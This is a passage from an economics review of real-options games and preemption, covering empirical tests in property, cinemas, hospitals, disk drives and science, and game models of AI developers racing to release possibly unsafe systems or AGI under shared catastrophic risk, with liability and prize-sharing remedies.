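One firm therefore enters immediately at a demand of 8, neither enters at 12, and at 17.5 the chance of a first entry is about 40% a year. In this market, stronger demand does not always bring firms in sooner. The upper regions matter when a market opens suddenly, but not when demand rises gradually from a low level, because one firm then enters at 7.2.

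Within the narrow third region, entry becomes very likely as demand falls towards 9.0, because following is then hardly better than leading. At 9.2, one of the two firms would probably enter within weeks. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015) describes the same effect in another investment game, where the rate of random entry grows without limit as the second mover's advantage vanishes. While firms in that game wait for each other, they take into account that the game will end as soon as conditions reach the region where both want to lead.

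Dai and colleagues assume that a coin toss picks the leader when both firms try to lead. Huisman and colleagues had questioned that assumption in the ordinary race. Other equilibria may also exist, as with joint waiting. Steg noted that even where leading beats following, firms need not race if they expect enough from continuing to wait.

### Learning from the leader's result

A follower may also gain by learning whether the project was worth doing. *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare* (Thijssen, Huisman and Kort, 2003) compares this to two football scouts watching the same player. They learn a little about his quality from each match, and both can wait for more before deciding.

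In their model, a project is either good or bad. Both firms see occasional signals, each right with a fixed probability above one half. As soon as one firm invests, both learn whether the project is good, so the follower invests only if it is. The leader risks investing in a bad project but gets a larger share of the market if the project is good.

Suppose investing costs 100 and a good project is worth 300 to a leader and 150 to a follower, while a bad one is worth nothing. If the firms believe the project is good with probability p, leading is worth 300p − 100 and following is worth 50p. The two are equal when p is 0.4. At 0.38, leading is worth 14 and following is worth 19. If signals are rare and weak, a firm gains little by waiting for another one, and waits mainly in the hope that its rival will invest. But a single good signal that is right 55% of the time would raise p to 0.43. Leading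 would then be worth 28 and following 21, so the war of attrition would turn into a race.

When p passes about 0.46, both firms invest at the same moment without waiting to learn whether the project is good. A good project shared equally is worth about 267 to each firm, based on the ratios in Thijssen, Huisman and Kort's example of two firms that choose how much to produce. At that level of confidence, a firm would rather risk investing in a bad project than wait to find out and accept the follower's smaller share.

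Décamps and Mariotti (2004) also studied two firms that can learn both from public news and from a rival's investment. According to Thijssen and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the model, public news can only be bad and is always accurate, so one report ends the game. The longer the firms go without news, the more likely the project is to be good. Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad, and news about a bad one takes two years to arrive on average. After a year without news, the chance that the project is good rises to 62%, and after two years to 73%. A firm therefore has a reason to wait even if its rival does nothing, and the prospect of seeing the rival's result gives it another. The two firms also differ, and neither knows exactly what kind of rival it faces, so they avoid the problem that identical firms have in settling who goes first.

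Dahl and Stokkereit (2019), in *A duopoly preemption game with two alternative stochastic investment choices*, combined cheaper imitation with learning. The follower sees whether the leader's technology earns high or low profits, and can then copy it at a discount or pay full price for a different one. For one set of parameter values, they found two separate ranges of demand in which firms race, and outside these ranges firms are reluctant to lead. If the leader's profits are low, the follower may also wait at some levels of demand to see which way demand moves before choosing between copying the poor technology cheaply and gambling on the alternative.

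### When competition lowers welfare

Thijssen and colleagues found that better signals can reduce expected welfare, which includes customers' gains as well as profits. A monopolist that receives better signals has more reason to wait for the next one, so its customers get the product later.

With two firms, better signals can also lead both to make the same mistake. Seeing the leader's result becomes less valuable, so the firms are more likely to invest at the same time. If the project turns out to be bad, both lose their outlay, whereas a follower would have kept its money.

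In Thijssen and colleagues' simulations, two firms produced higher welfare than one when signals were rare or unreliable, because firms had little to gain by waiting and customers benefited from the competition. When signals were frequent and reliable, a monopoly produced higher welfare, because competing firms invested before they had received information worth waiting for. The simulations don't prove a general result, but they suggest that the case for competition is weakest when firms can learn the most by waiting.

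### Releasing AI systems that may be unsafe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies the same conflict between getting ahead and learning. Two firms can each release an AI system, which may be safe or unsafe, in one of two periods. If a firm releases its system in the first period, everyone learns whether it is safe. An unsafe system causes a disaster, and the firm withdraws the system and pays for part of the damage. A firm that waits can test its system privately during the first period. The test never labels a safe system unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one.

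A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci attributed this advantage to user data, the use of a good model to help build the next one, and the cost of switching suppliers. They also assumed that the two systems' risks are correlated, because most developers rely on similar models and methods.

Suppose a safe system earns 100 per period for a firm that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs its developer 100, and a system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases alone then loses an average of 10 in the first period. Suppose also that the test is perfect and that the first mover keeps 80% of the market. The firms would do best to wait, since they would learn as much from the test as from a release. The table gives a firm's expected profit over both periods.

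| Risks of the two systems | Both wait | Both release early | Releasing early alone | Waiting while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34.9 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Identical | 22.5 | 17.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |

If the risks are independent, a firm should do whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or releasing early. Choi and colleagues attributed early release in this case to the fear of missing out. If the risks are identical, a firm does better to release early whatever its rival does. Both firms then release untested systems and expect 17.5 each instead of 22.5.

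Similar technology makes this race more likely because a head start helps only against a rival whose system is also safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, a perfect test keeps it off the market, and a firm with a safe system gets all the customers in the second period even if it waited. With independent risks, both systems are safe about 20% of the time, so the head start is worth 6 on average. With identical risks, both are safe 45% of the time, and it is worth 13.5. A firm that releases alone loses 10 in the first period, but only 5 if its rival releases too, because the two share the losses.

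Firms can also release later than is best for their joint profit. Suppose the risks are identical, the chance that a system is unsafe is 60%, the test misses one unsafe system in four and the first mover keeps only 60% of the market. If both firms release early, each expects 10. If both wait for their tests, each expects 6.9, because they may still release an unsafe system in the second period. A firm that waits while its rival releases expects 16, since it learns from the rival's release whether its own system is safe. A firm that releases alone expects 4. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, and neither releases early.

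Whether firms race or free-ride depends largely on how dangerous the systems are. Suppose a disaster costs the developer as much as one period's profit and the first mover keeps 80% of the market. A race to release can then occur when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50% and about 62%, and free-riding can occur between about 62% and 73%. Above that range, neither firm releases early, which is also best for their joint profit. Within the free-riding range, more similar technology generally makes free-riding more likely, because a firm can learn more about its own system from its rival's result. The problem can also arise when systems are less likely to be unsafe, if a disaster costs more. If it cost the developer nine times one period's profit, early release would lose money on average once the chance of an unsafe system exceeded 10%.

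Better tests do not reliably solve either problem. Choi and colleagues found that, in most cases, a distortion can become more likely and then less likely as the test improves. When a firm learns more from its own test than it would from its rival's experience, it has little reason to let the rival go first, and the rival's early release makes the firm keener to release too.

These comparisons count only the firms' profits. Even when firms release later than would be most profitable for them, the release may be too early for the public, which bears any damage the developer does not pay for. For a developer without rivals, Choi and colleagues calculated the liability that would make its timing best for society. If customers gain three times as much as the firm earns, the firm receives a quarter of the total benefit and should pay a quarter of the damage. With two firms, the right liability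 aligns their joint interest with society's, but each still has its own reason to race or free-ride. Choi and colleagues suggested reducing first-mover advantages and the similarity of systems, and saw a case for direct regulation where governments cannot do either.

The model leaves out the lower costs a developer might face by copying a rival. If AI developers can catch up cheaply, they have a further reason to wait. The model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. If withdrawal were impossible, a firm that released early could no longer use what it learned to avoid later losses. Finally, the model assumes that a disaster never hurts the other developer, which gains the whole market if its own system is safe.

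## Testing the models against what firms have done

Economists can usually see when a firm invested, but not its threshold or whether it feared that a rival would invest first. An early investment is therefore weak evidence of preemption by itself. In the entry example, a firm that enters at a demand of 5.33 may be racing a rival, or it may have no rival and an entry cost of 67 instead of 100.

The response to volatility is more informative because the models' predictions about it differ. The table shows how the first investment in the earlier examples changes when volatility rises from 10% to 20%.

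| Who invests | Threshold at 10% volatility | Threshold at 20% volatility | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone firm | 5.7 | 8.0 | 41% |
| Two firms waiting together to upgrade | 11.4 | 16.0 | 41% |
| Many identical firms with free entry | 5.7 | 8.0 | 41% |
| Two firms racing, with known costs | 4.3 | 5.3 | 25% |
| A firm with one rival whose cost is secret | 5.2 | 6.0 | 16% |
| A firm with ten such rivals | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1% |

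If firms race, volatility should delay them less than it delays a lone firm. If their costs are also secret, the delay should almost vanish as the number of rivals grows. Firms that wait together should respond to volatility as strongly as a lone firm. A few firms that expand in small steps should too, because in Grenadier's formula volatility raises the price at which they build by the same percentage however many firms there are.

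The main difficulty is that rivals gather where prospects are good. Ten developers may own land in a neighbourhood because many people want to live there, and strong demand would lead even a lone developer to build early. Someone who compared neighbourhoods with many developers to those with few could easily attribute early building to fear of rivals when demand caused it.

In *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion*, Gil, Houde and colleagues (2024) pointed out the further problem that firms respond to the threat of entry, which nobody can observe directly. A town may have a single cinema because no other owner wanted to open one there, or because the first owner moved early enough to keep the others out.

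### Condominiums and offices

The closest test of the predictions about volatility is *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009), which covers 1,214 condominium developments built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. It estimates how the chance that a developer would start building in a given month depended on local prices, price volatility, interest rates and the number of potential competitors nearby.

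An increase in volatility of one standard deviation reduced the monthly chance of development by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices would. Bulan and colleagues cited Cunningham's similar estimate of 11.3% for the Seattle area.

Developers may have delayed because they disliked risk, rather than because they valued the option to wait. Bulan and colleagues therefore separated the risk that moves with the stock market from the risk specific to local property. In standard finance theory, investors demand a higher return only for the first kind, because they can diversify away the second. Local volatility alone still reduced the chance of development by 11%. But small developers with all their money in Vancouver can't diversify, so dislike of risk could explain this result too.

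The number of competitors helps to separate the two explanations, because a developer who merely dislikes risk has no reason to mind it less when more rivals are nearby. Bulan and colleagues counted the other projects that developers built within a kilometre over the next four years. With the average number of competitors, 23, a one-standard-deviation rise in volatility reduced the chance of development by 13%. With 50% more competitors, the reduction was 9%, and for the 5% of projects with the most competitors, local volatility had almost no effect.

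Bulan and colleagues found that the number of competitors had no detectable effect of its own, and took this as a sign that hidden differences in demand were not driving their results. The models support this argument. In a regression of this kind, the separate effect of competitors is their effect when volatility is zero. Strong demand would hasten building even without volatility, but a race need not, since in the entry example without uncertainty, the lone firm and the first of two racing firms both enter at a demand of 4.

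Bulan and colleagues saw their findings as support for Grenadier's model of firms that expand in small steps. The findings fit race models better, especially those with secret costs, in which the effect of volatility fades as the number of rivals grows. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, too, volatility mattered only to people without rivals. The experimenters decided who had rivals, so better prospects could not have attracted the competition.

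In two of the four main versions of the Vancouver test, the link between competition and the effect of volatility was significant only at the 10% level. The count of competitors also relies on hindsight, because it includes only projects that developers later built. A neighbour who owned a suitable site but never built on it may have been just as threatening.

Bulan and colleagues also looked for the rush to build in falling markets that Grenadier's 1996 model predicts. At a given price level, developers were more likely to build when recent prices pointed to either a rapid rise or a rapid fall. Each additional percentage point of expected monthly decline raised the chance of development by about 6.5%. Bulan and colleagues took this as evidence for Grenadier's explanation. But a lone developer who expects prices to fall also has less reason to wait, as McDonald and Siegel's calculations showed.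 A larger rush on sites with more competitors would be stronger evidence.

Office construction provides a second test. Schwartz and Torous (2007), in *Commercial Office Space*, measured competition with a Herfindahl ratio, which is high when a few developers do most of the building in a local market. They found more building starts in more competitive markets, and their evidence suggested that volatility delayed construction less there. The volatility result agrees with the Vancouver evidence. The result on building starts is harder to interpret, because a boom that attracts new developers would both lower the ratio and increase building.

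Other property studies test the option to wait but not the effect of rivals. In *Office Construction in Singapore and Hong Kong*, Fu and Jennen (2008) found that expected growth in demand lowers the rent developers require before they build, and that this effect is larger when volatility is high.

The amount of value that competition can destroy also depends on how much the option was worth. According to Bulan and colleagues, Quigg estimated in 1993 that the option to wait made up only about 6% of the value of undeveloped industrial land in Seattle. If a race destroyed half the value of an option like that, the price of the land would fall by about 3%.

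### Oil wells

If volatility delays investment, that shows only that the theory predicts the right direction. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested the size of the delay using oil drilling in Texas. He estimated a model of the firms' investment problem and compared their actual response to changes in volatility with the optimal response.

The two were similar in size. Kellogg also calculated that a firm would lose a significant amount by ignoring changes in volatility. The volatility implied by the prices of options on oil futures explained drilling better than measures based on past prices did, so drillers seem to look ahead when they decide whether to wait. This is good evidence that firms can follow something close to the threshold rule, even if few of them calculate a β, but it does not show what they do when a rival may move first.

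Rivalry is hard to study in oil drilling because a neighbour's well can affect when a firm drills in two opposite ways. If both firms draw on the same reservoir, the neighbour may take oil that the firm would have pumped, so the firm has a reason to drill early. But waiting lets the firm learn about the rock from the neighbour's results.

*Strategic Learning and Corporate Investment* isolates the second reason by using infill wells, which it defines as wells that a firm drills after it has acquired the mineral rights and an initial well is in place. At that stage, a neighbour's drilling materially affects the value of the firm's own wells only through the information it reveals, and there is little advantage in going first. If firms delay these wells when neighbours are about to drill, they are probably waiting to learn. Because there is little advantage in going first, infill wells cannot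 show which motive is stronger when a firm has both.

There is also evidence on wars of attrition, in which each firm wants its rival to move first. *Estimating a War of Attrition* (Takahashi 2011) studies American cinemas between 1949 and 1955, when television was taking away their customers. The costly move was to close, and Takahashi found that owners who were losing money stayed open if they expected to outlast their competitors. Because his model assumes a war of attrition, the result is stronger evidence about how such a war would affect closures than about whether owners were fighting one.

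### Drive-in theatres

Drive-in theatres were spreading across the United States while ordinary cinemas were closing. Gil and colleagues used the drive-ins to test for preemption. Their test relies on market size and doesn't require observing the threat of entry.

Suppose it costs 100 to open a theatre this year and 60 next year, and two theatres would divide a town's profits equally. Ignore the first year's profits. If the town is worth 50 to a single theatre, nobody enters. If it is worth 200, opening early would not keep a rival out, because the rival could pay 60 next year for profits worth 100, so both owners wait for the lower cost. If the town is worth 110, a second theatre would pay 60 for profits worth only 55, so an owner who opens this year keeps the town and gains 10.

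Early entry to keep rivals out should therefore be most common in medium-sized markets. Demand alone would make early entry more common as markets grow, with no decline in the largest markets.

Gil and colleagues needed a measure of market size that did not also affect the cost of entry. Population was unsuitable because it may influence labour and entry costs. They used the share of days with a maximum temperature between 25°C and 35°C, since drive-ins often had to close in bad weather. Their main sample covers the 1,996 counties that had at least one drive-in between 1945 and 1957. A fifth of these counties had one before 1950.

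After adjustment for population, income, car ownership and other differences, the chance of early entry rose with the share of warm days until that share reached about 47%, then fell. Counties in the warmest fifth were less likely to have an early drive-in than those in the next fifth. By 1957, however, the warmest counties had at least as many drive-ins as the others, so the heat had not made them worse markets.

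This is a clever answer to the problem that rivals gather where prospects are good, but the evidence is not overwhelming. The main test for a decline in the warmest counties gave a p-value of 0.045. When Gil and colleagues used the number of years until the first entry instead, the p-value was 0.069, and an older version of the test gave no significant result. The average county had warm weather on only 34% of days, so the decline depends on a minority of hot counties. Anything else that delayed the first drive-ins in those counties without reducing the eventual number of drive-ins could produce the same pattern.

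To estimate the size of the effect, Gil and colleagues built a model in which entry becomes more attractive over time. They compared a case in which each owner could respond to what the others had done with one in which owners committed to their entry plans in advance and so had no reason to preempt. Preemption increased the number of early entrants by up to 50% in medium-sized markets but left the eventual number of theatres unchanged. The version of the paper published in 2026, whose abstract appears in Compass Lexecon's *Preemptive Entry and Technology Diffusion* (2026), lowers the 50% figure to 40%. In both versions of the paper, preemption raised entry costs by about 5% and reduced the firms' expected value by only about 1%.

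The loss is much smaller than in the entry example, where the race to be first destroys a third of what the two firms would have if one had an undisputed right to lead. One likely reason is that firms in the estimated model don't know everything about each other's payoffs, while the two firms in the example are identical and know it. Many drive-in markets were also too small or too large for preemption to matter.

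### Hospital scanners and disk drives

Competition can change when firms invest even if none of them tries to preempt a rival. A hospital that buys an MRI scanner may attract patients from another hospital. Economists call this business stealing. The buyer gains from these patients but doesn't count the other hospital's loss. A hospital that is also trying to preempt its rival has another reason to buy early, which is to delay the rival's purchase.

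Schmidt-Dengler (2006), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, estimated the effects of business stealing and preemption separately for American hospitals. Competition substantially changed when hospitals adopted MRI and the payoffs they received. Most of the change came from business stealing, and preemption accounted for a significant but small share. In the entry example, by contrast, the second firm's entry and the rush to be first each account for half of the loss.

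Research on Japan also found business stealing to be important. *The Welfare Consequences of Free Entry in Vertical Relationships* presents simulations in which free entry leads medical institutions to buy too many MRI scanners. Taxing scanners or limiting their adoption would increase welfare substantially. A rule that only decided which hospital could buy first would therefore leave much of the waste.

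Preemption seems to have mattered more among hard disk drive manufacturers. *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) studies the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998. Established manufacturers had a strong reason to delay, because the new drives would take sales from their old ones, but each could also discourage others by moving early.

Over the first half of the period, the share of new firms that had adopted the smaller drive averaged 10.3 percentage points higher than the share of established firms that had. Igami estimated what this gap would have been with one influence removed at a time.

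| Simulation | Average gap between new and established firms |
|---|---|
| All influences present | 10.3 points |
| Established firms ignore lost sales of old drives | 5.3 points |
| No firm tries to influence its rivals | 16.5 points |
| Established firms lose their cost advantage | 51.7 points |

Preemption thus removed more than a third of the gap that would otherwise have existed, and the fear of losing existing sales accounted for about half of what remained. In the model, an established firm's chance of adopting in a given year rose to 37% in 1988, as demand for the new drives was about to take off. It then dropped to 1% because about a dozen firms were already making the drives and another could no longer expect to recover its costs.

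In the simulation without preemption, each firm treats the number of competitors at every date as given, so it ignores how its own decision affects others. Igami acknowledged that one could also describe this as removing all strategic interaction over time. The six-point difference may therefore include effects other than the fear of being second.

Igami also simulated a patent, announced in advance, that let only the first adopters make the new drives. Seven of the 11 established firms adopted immediately, and no others could follow. Up to 1998, the industry spent $25.6 billion less on innovation and customers lost $18.1 billion, so total welfare rose by 0.5%. But after 1998, welfare was $12.8 billion lower than without the patent, which far outweighed the gain. Much of the firms' spending was duplication, but competition benefited customers for years afterwards.

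### Scientists who fear being scooped

Scientists also must decide how long to keep improving a project when someone else may finish first. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that assigns each structure objective measures of quality. Economists can therefore see whether competition leads scientists to publish sooner and do worse work.

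Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, found that structures with greater scientific potential attracted more competition, took less time and were of lower quality. In their model, a scientist weighs the benefit of letting a project mature against the risk that someone else will publish first. Important projects attract more competitors, so scientists rush them most and do them less well.

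Important proteins may be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publication and priority, and found the same pattern, but weaker. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the pattern should have been equally strong in both groups. Hill and Stein put the total cost of improving the low-quality structures since the archive opened in 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

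The scientists rushed even though the reward for coming second was fairly large. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) compares the winners and losers of races to publish the same discovery. Losing teams received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in top journals. In a 2023 version of the paper, Hill and Stein found that losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish at all, and they concluded that these races are not winner-take-all. In the entry example, by contrast, following at a demand of 8 is worth only half as much as leading.

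A firm in the standard option game can hurry only by investing at lower demand. A scientist can also hurry by working less carefully, and part of the resulting harm falls on colleagues who later rely on the structure. A measure of the racers' own losses would omit the harm to those colleagues.

### Where the evidence is thin

The least tested prediction is that rivals can wait together without an agreement. Firms that wait leave no investment date to study, and they look much like firms with no good project. The Vancouver data include only completed developments. Bulan and colleagues checked for bias by cutting the data off at 1994 and treating later projects as still unbuilt. The effect of volatility remained, but the data omit sites whose owners were still waiting in 1998.

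An economist could look for markets in which two or three rivals respond to volatility as strongly as a lone firm does. Such a response would be consistent with joint waiting and hard to explain as a preemption race. Most of the evidence from Vancouver concerns sites with far more competitors, where joint waiting is least likely.

These studies also don't measure how much of the option's value a race destroys. Bulan and colleagues measured how competition changes developers' response to volatility, but not what the developers lost. Gil and colleagues estimated the loss from preemption, but the theatre owners in their model are waiting for entry to become predictably more profitable, not to find out whether a drive-in is worth building. Their 1% estimate therefore applies to a race like Fudenberg and Tirole's, and the loss could be larger or smaller where uncertainty is the main reason to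 wait.

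## Adding a disaster that would strike every competitor

In the models so far, a firm that moves too early mostly hurts itself. Its rival may lose customers but isn't harmed by its mistakes, and in Choi and colleagues' model a disaster at one AI developer can even leave the market to the other. Many people who work on advanced AI fear a mistake that would ruin careful developers along with the careless one. Economists and philosophers have recently modeled whether such a danger would make everybody wait, and have reached different conclusions.

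Most of these models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all of the work that now requires human thought, or superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. In each model, one competitor's move exposes all the competitors to a shared loss, Z, the expected damage to each.

### How the disaster drops out of the calculation

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that the size of the disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy. In his model, the first of two players to deploy an AGI pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π, and a safe one is worth V, of which the leader keeps a share 1 − S and the follower gets S without paying anything. An unsafe one causes a disaster that costs each player D, no matter who deployed it. The two positions are therefore worth

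L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage (1 − π)D is the shared loss Z, and it appears in both lines. The race begins where L equals F, so Z cancels and leaves

V = I/((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 18, the AGI is safe with a probability of 90%, a disaster costs each player 90 and the winner takes everything. The shared loss is then 9. The players race once V reaches 20, although each expects to lose 9 there. A developer that had no rival and counted only its own risk would break even at 30. Tan called the range between these two values, where players deploy at an expected loss, the suicide region. A worse disaster widens this region. If it cost each player 180, they would still race at 20, but the break-even value would rise to 40.

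Tan contrasted this with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't launch a first strike can expect to survive, so the damage from a war counts against launching but not against waiting. A player that holds back in the AGI race can't count on surviving, because its rival's AGI could destroy it too.

Tan let V move randomly, as demand does in option games, but he compared only the payoffs at the moment of deployment. His thresholds therefore leave out the value of waiting and don't depend on volatility. With β at 2 and the chance of safety fixed at 90%, a developer without rivals would wait until V reached 60, twice its break-even value. Compared with that threshold, the race brings deployment forward by even more than the suicide region suggests.

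The race becomes worse if each player believes it is the safer developer. Suppose a player puts its own chance of deploying safely at 90% and its rival's at 80%. It then believes that going first reduces its expected damage by 0.1 × 90, or 9. Tan called this the saviour premium. It lowers the player's threshold from 20 to 10. If the disaster cost 180, the premium would be 18 and the threshold would fall to zero, so the player would deploy an AGI of no commercial value to prevent its rival from deploying one. The players who fear the disaster most would then have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer developer, even though at most one is right.

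### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposed two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make the leader pay for a disaster in addition to suffering it. A planner who counted the damage to both players would deploy only when V reached 40. To raise the race threshold to 40, the leader's liability must be 2D, or 180 in the example. Tan acknowledged that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, and that no court would remain to collect the debt after an existential disaster.

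He therefore suggested that developers hand over capital before deployment and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. This would require much less money than his formula implies. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 10% of the time, so the certain loss of a deposit of 18 would have the same effect as a 10% chance of paying 180.

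The other remedy is to guarantee the follower part of the prize, for example through a windfall clause, which is a promise to share very large profits from AI. In the example, guaranteeing the follower 25% raises the race threshold to 40. At 50%, neither player would want to lead, since the follower would get half the prize without paying for deployment. Tan thought it might be wise to set the share too high, because the benefits of AGI can still be recovered after a delay, while a catastrophe is irreversible.

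He saw verification as useful but incomplete. If a developer can confirm that its rival is years away from deployment, it can wait as if it had no rival. But a developer that sees its rival is about to finish first may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Sharing the prize would weaken that temptation.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) adds a broker that arranges for laboratories to share computing power and data. Because sharing would speed up progress, the broker charges a fee that covers the extra risk. It also excludes laboratories that cheat from future deals. The scheme relies on laboratories finding it costly to make such deals directly, and it has to start before progress becomes too fast.

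### If holding back changes what the rival does

The cancellation depends on how Tan valued the follower's position. He assumed that if one player holds back, its rival still deploys at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. The player that holds back therefore gives up the prize without delaying deployment or making disaster less likely.

Suppose instead that a player who holds back delays the first deployment long enough to raise the chance of safety from 90% to 92%. Following now carries an expected loss of 7.2 instead of 9, and the threshold rises from 20 to 22. With a loss of 900 from the disaster, the threshold would rise to 40. The size of the disaster therefore matters again if one player's restraint makes the outcome even slightly safer.

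Tan defended his assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each player should expect its opponent to press ahead. That may be true, but a model that assumes a race can only show what happens in one, not that a race is the only possible outcome. The running example can test whether it is, because its firms may also wait together.

Suppose that the first entry into the market costs each of the two firms Z, including the one that has not entered. The second entry causes no further damage. The values of leading and following become

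L = 25Y − 100 − 0.78125Y² − Z

F = 0.390625Y² − Z

They are equal at a demand of 5.33, whatever Z is. At that level each firm is worth 11.1 − Z, so racing is still profitable if Z is below 11.1.

The firms might instead plan to enter together, and would then treat Z as an addition to the entry cost. With half the market each, they would do best to wait until demand reached 0.16 × (100 + Z). This plan is an equilibrium only if neither firm can gain by entering earlier, which requires that

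25Y − (100 + Z) − 0.78125Y² ≤ 39.0625Y²/(100 + Z)

at every demand up to 16. The left side is the value of going first and the right side is the value of waiting together. The condition holds once Z is at least 50.

| Shared loss Z | Race starts at | Leader breaks even at | Each firm's value in a race, at a demand of 4 | Each firm's value if both wait, at a demand of 4 | Is waiting together an equilibrium? |
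|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.33 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 | No |
| 10 | 5.33 | 5.3 | 0.6 | 5.7 | No |
| 30 | 5.33 | 6.5 | −10.6 | 4.8 | No |
| 50 | 5.33 | 8.0 | −21.9 | 4.2 | Yes |
| 100 | 5.33 | 16.0 | −50.0 | 3.1 | Yes |

When Z is between 11.1 and 50, the firms are in the trap that Tan described. If Z is 30 and both firms plan to wait, one could enter alone when demand reaches 12 and be worth 57.5, compared with 43.3 if it kept waiting. The usual undercutting then brings the first entry forward to a demand of 5.33, where each firm loses 18.9. Each would prefer that nobody entered yet, but a firm that holds back suffers the same damage a moment later when its rival enters.

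If the damage is 50 or more, going first is no longer worth the harm a firm would do to itself, provided its rival is really waiting. The shared loss gives both firms a reason to wait, much as existing profits did in the upgrade example. The race at 5.33 is also still an equilibrium, because a firm that expects its rival to enter can't avoid the damage by waiting. A larger disaster can therefore let firms avoid the race, but if they do race, they enter just as early.

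It also makes a firm less likely to stop waiting because it suspects its rival will move. Suppose demand has reached 12 and both firms are still waiting. With a Z of 50, even a slight suspicion that the rival is about to move would justify going first. With a Z of 100, a firm should keep waiting unless it thinks the chance of the rival moving is above 57%. With a Z of 200, that threshold rises to 81%.

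This weakens Tan's claim that a warning shot, a limited disaster that alerts everyone to the danger, would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or prize-sharing. If such an event raised both firms' estimate of Z from 30 to 60, the race threshold would stay at 5.33, but the firms could wait together without any new rules. Each would still need a reason to expect the other to wait.

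### When restraint serves self-interest

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) also uses Tan's cancellation, but as only half of its argument. Two countries each choose either a careful pace of development or a faster one that puts less into reducing risk. Exactly one will develop AGI, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing it, and if only one speeds up, the careful country's chance falls to x. Both countries' payoffs fall by c if either speeds up.

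Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 25%. The table shows what a country can expect.

| The country's choice | Rival's choice | Value if c is 10 | Value if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Careful | 70 | 50 |
| Careful | Fast | 30 | 10 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 30 |

If the rival speeds up, a country loses 20 by staying careful, whatever the size of c. The cost falls on it either way, so it cancels as it does for Tan. If the rival is careful, the country causes the cost itself by speeding up, and the cost does not cancel. Speeding up then pays only if

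(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

In the example, the left side is 20. When c is 10, each country speeds up whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, and both prefer to be careful.

Tan mostly agrees with Abraham and colleagues about the arithmetic but disagrees about what a country should expect of its rival. Tan treats the rival as already racing, while Abraham and colleagues treat it as yet to choose, so a severe enough danger gives both sides a reason to coordinate. They added that this helps only if each country can verify what the other is doing. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) had likewise called the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They argued that a country which believes superintelligence would be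 militarily decisive should, for the same reason, expect a race to risk great-power war and loss of control of the technology.

In a second version of the RAND model, countries invest and earn returns from ordinary AI each round until one of them develops AGI. Careful development can then be stable even if c is too small to make it stable in a single round. With a c of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, careful development is stable if a country earns 1.1 more per round when both are careful than it would by speeding up alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 10 more. Cooperation that works while AGI seems distant may therefore break down as AGI approaches. If countries can punish a breach by speeding up for good, cooperation is even easier when AGI is distant, because both would lose many rounds of better returns after a breach.

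A country in the RAND model can never gain by being careful alone, because the harm arises as soon as either country speeds up. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for such a gain. In its model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The loss from a catastrophe, C, can exceed the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

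The following calculation uses their 15% and made-up chances of winning. Suppose that losing is worth nothing, that two equally capable states have even chances if both race or both pause, and that a state that races while the other pauses wins 80% of the time. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and it is safe if the winner paused. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.68 − 0.12C and pausing is worth 0.5, so a state should pause when C is above 1.5. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.2 − 0.12C, so a state should pause only when C is above 7.5.

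Below 1.5, both states race, which Roussel and colleagues called Preemption. Between 1.5 and 7.5, either both race or both pause, depending on trust. Above 7.5, each pauses whatever the other does, which they called Safe Harmony. A state can gain from pausing alone because it might still win, and its safer system would then spare everyone the risk.

The fourth case, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leading state wins 95% of the time if both make the same choice, and still wins 80% of the time if it pauses while the other races. It then does better to pause for almost any C, because pausing lowers its chance of winning only a little and avoids most of the danger. Its large lead lets it be careful, as in the cost-gap example. But the other state will race as long as C is below 4, since the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

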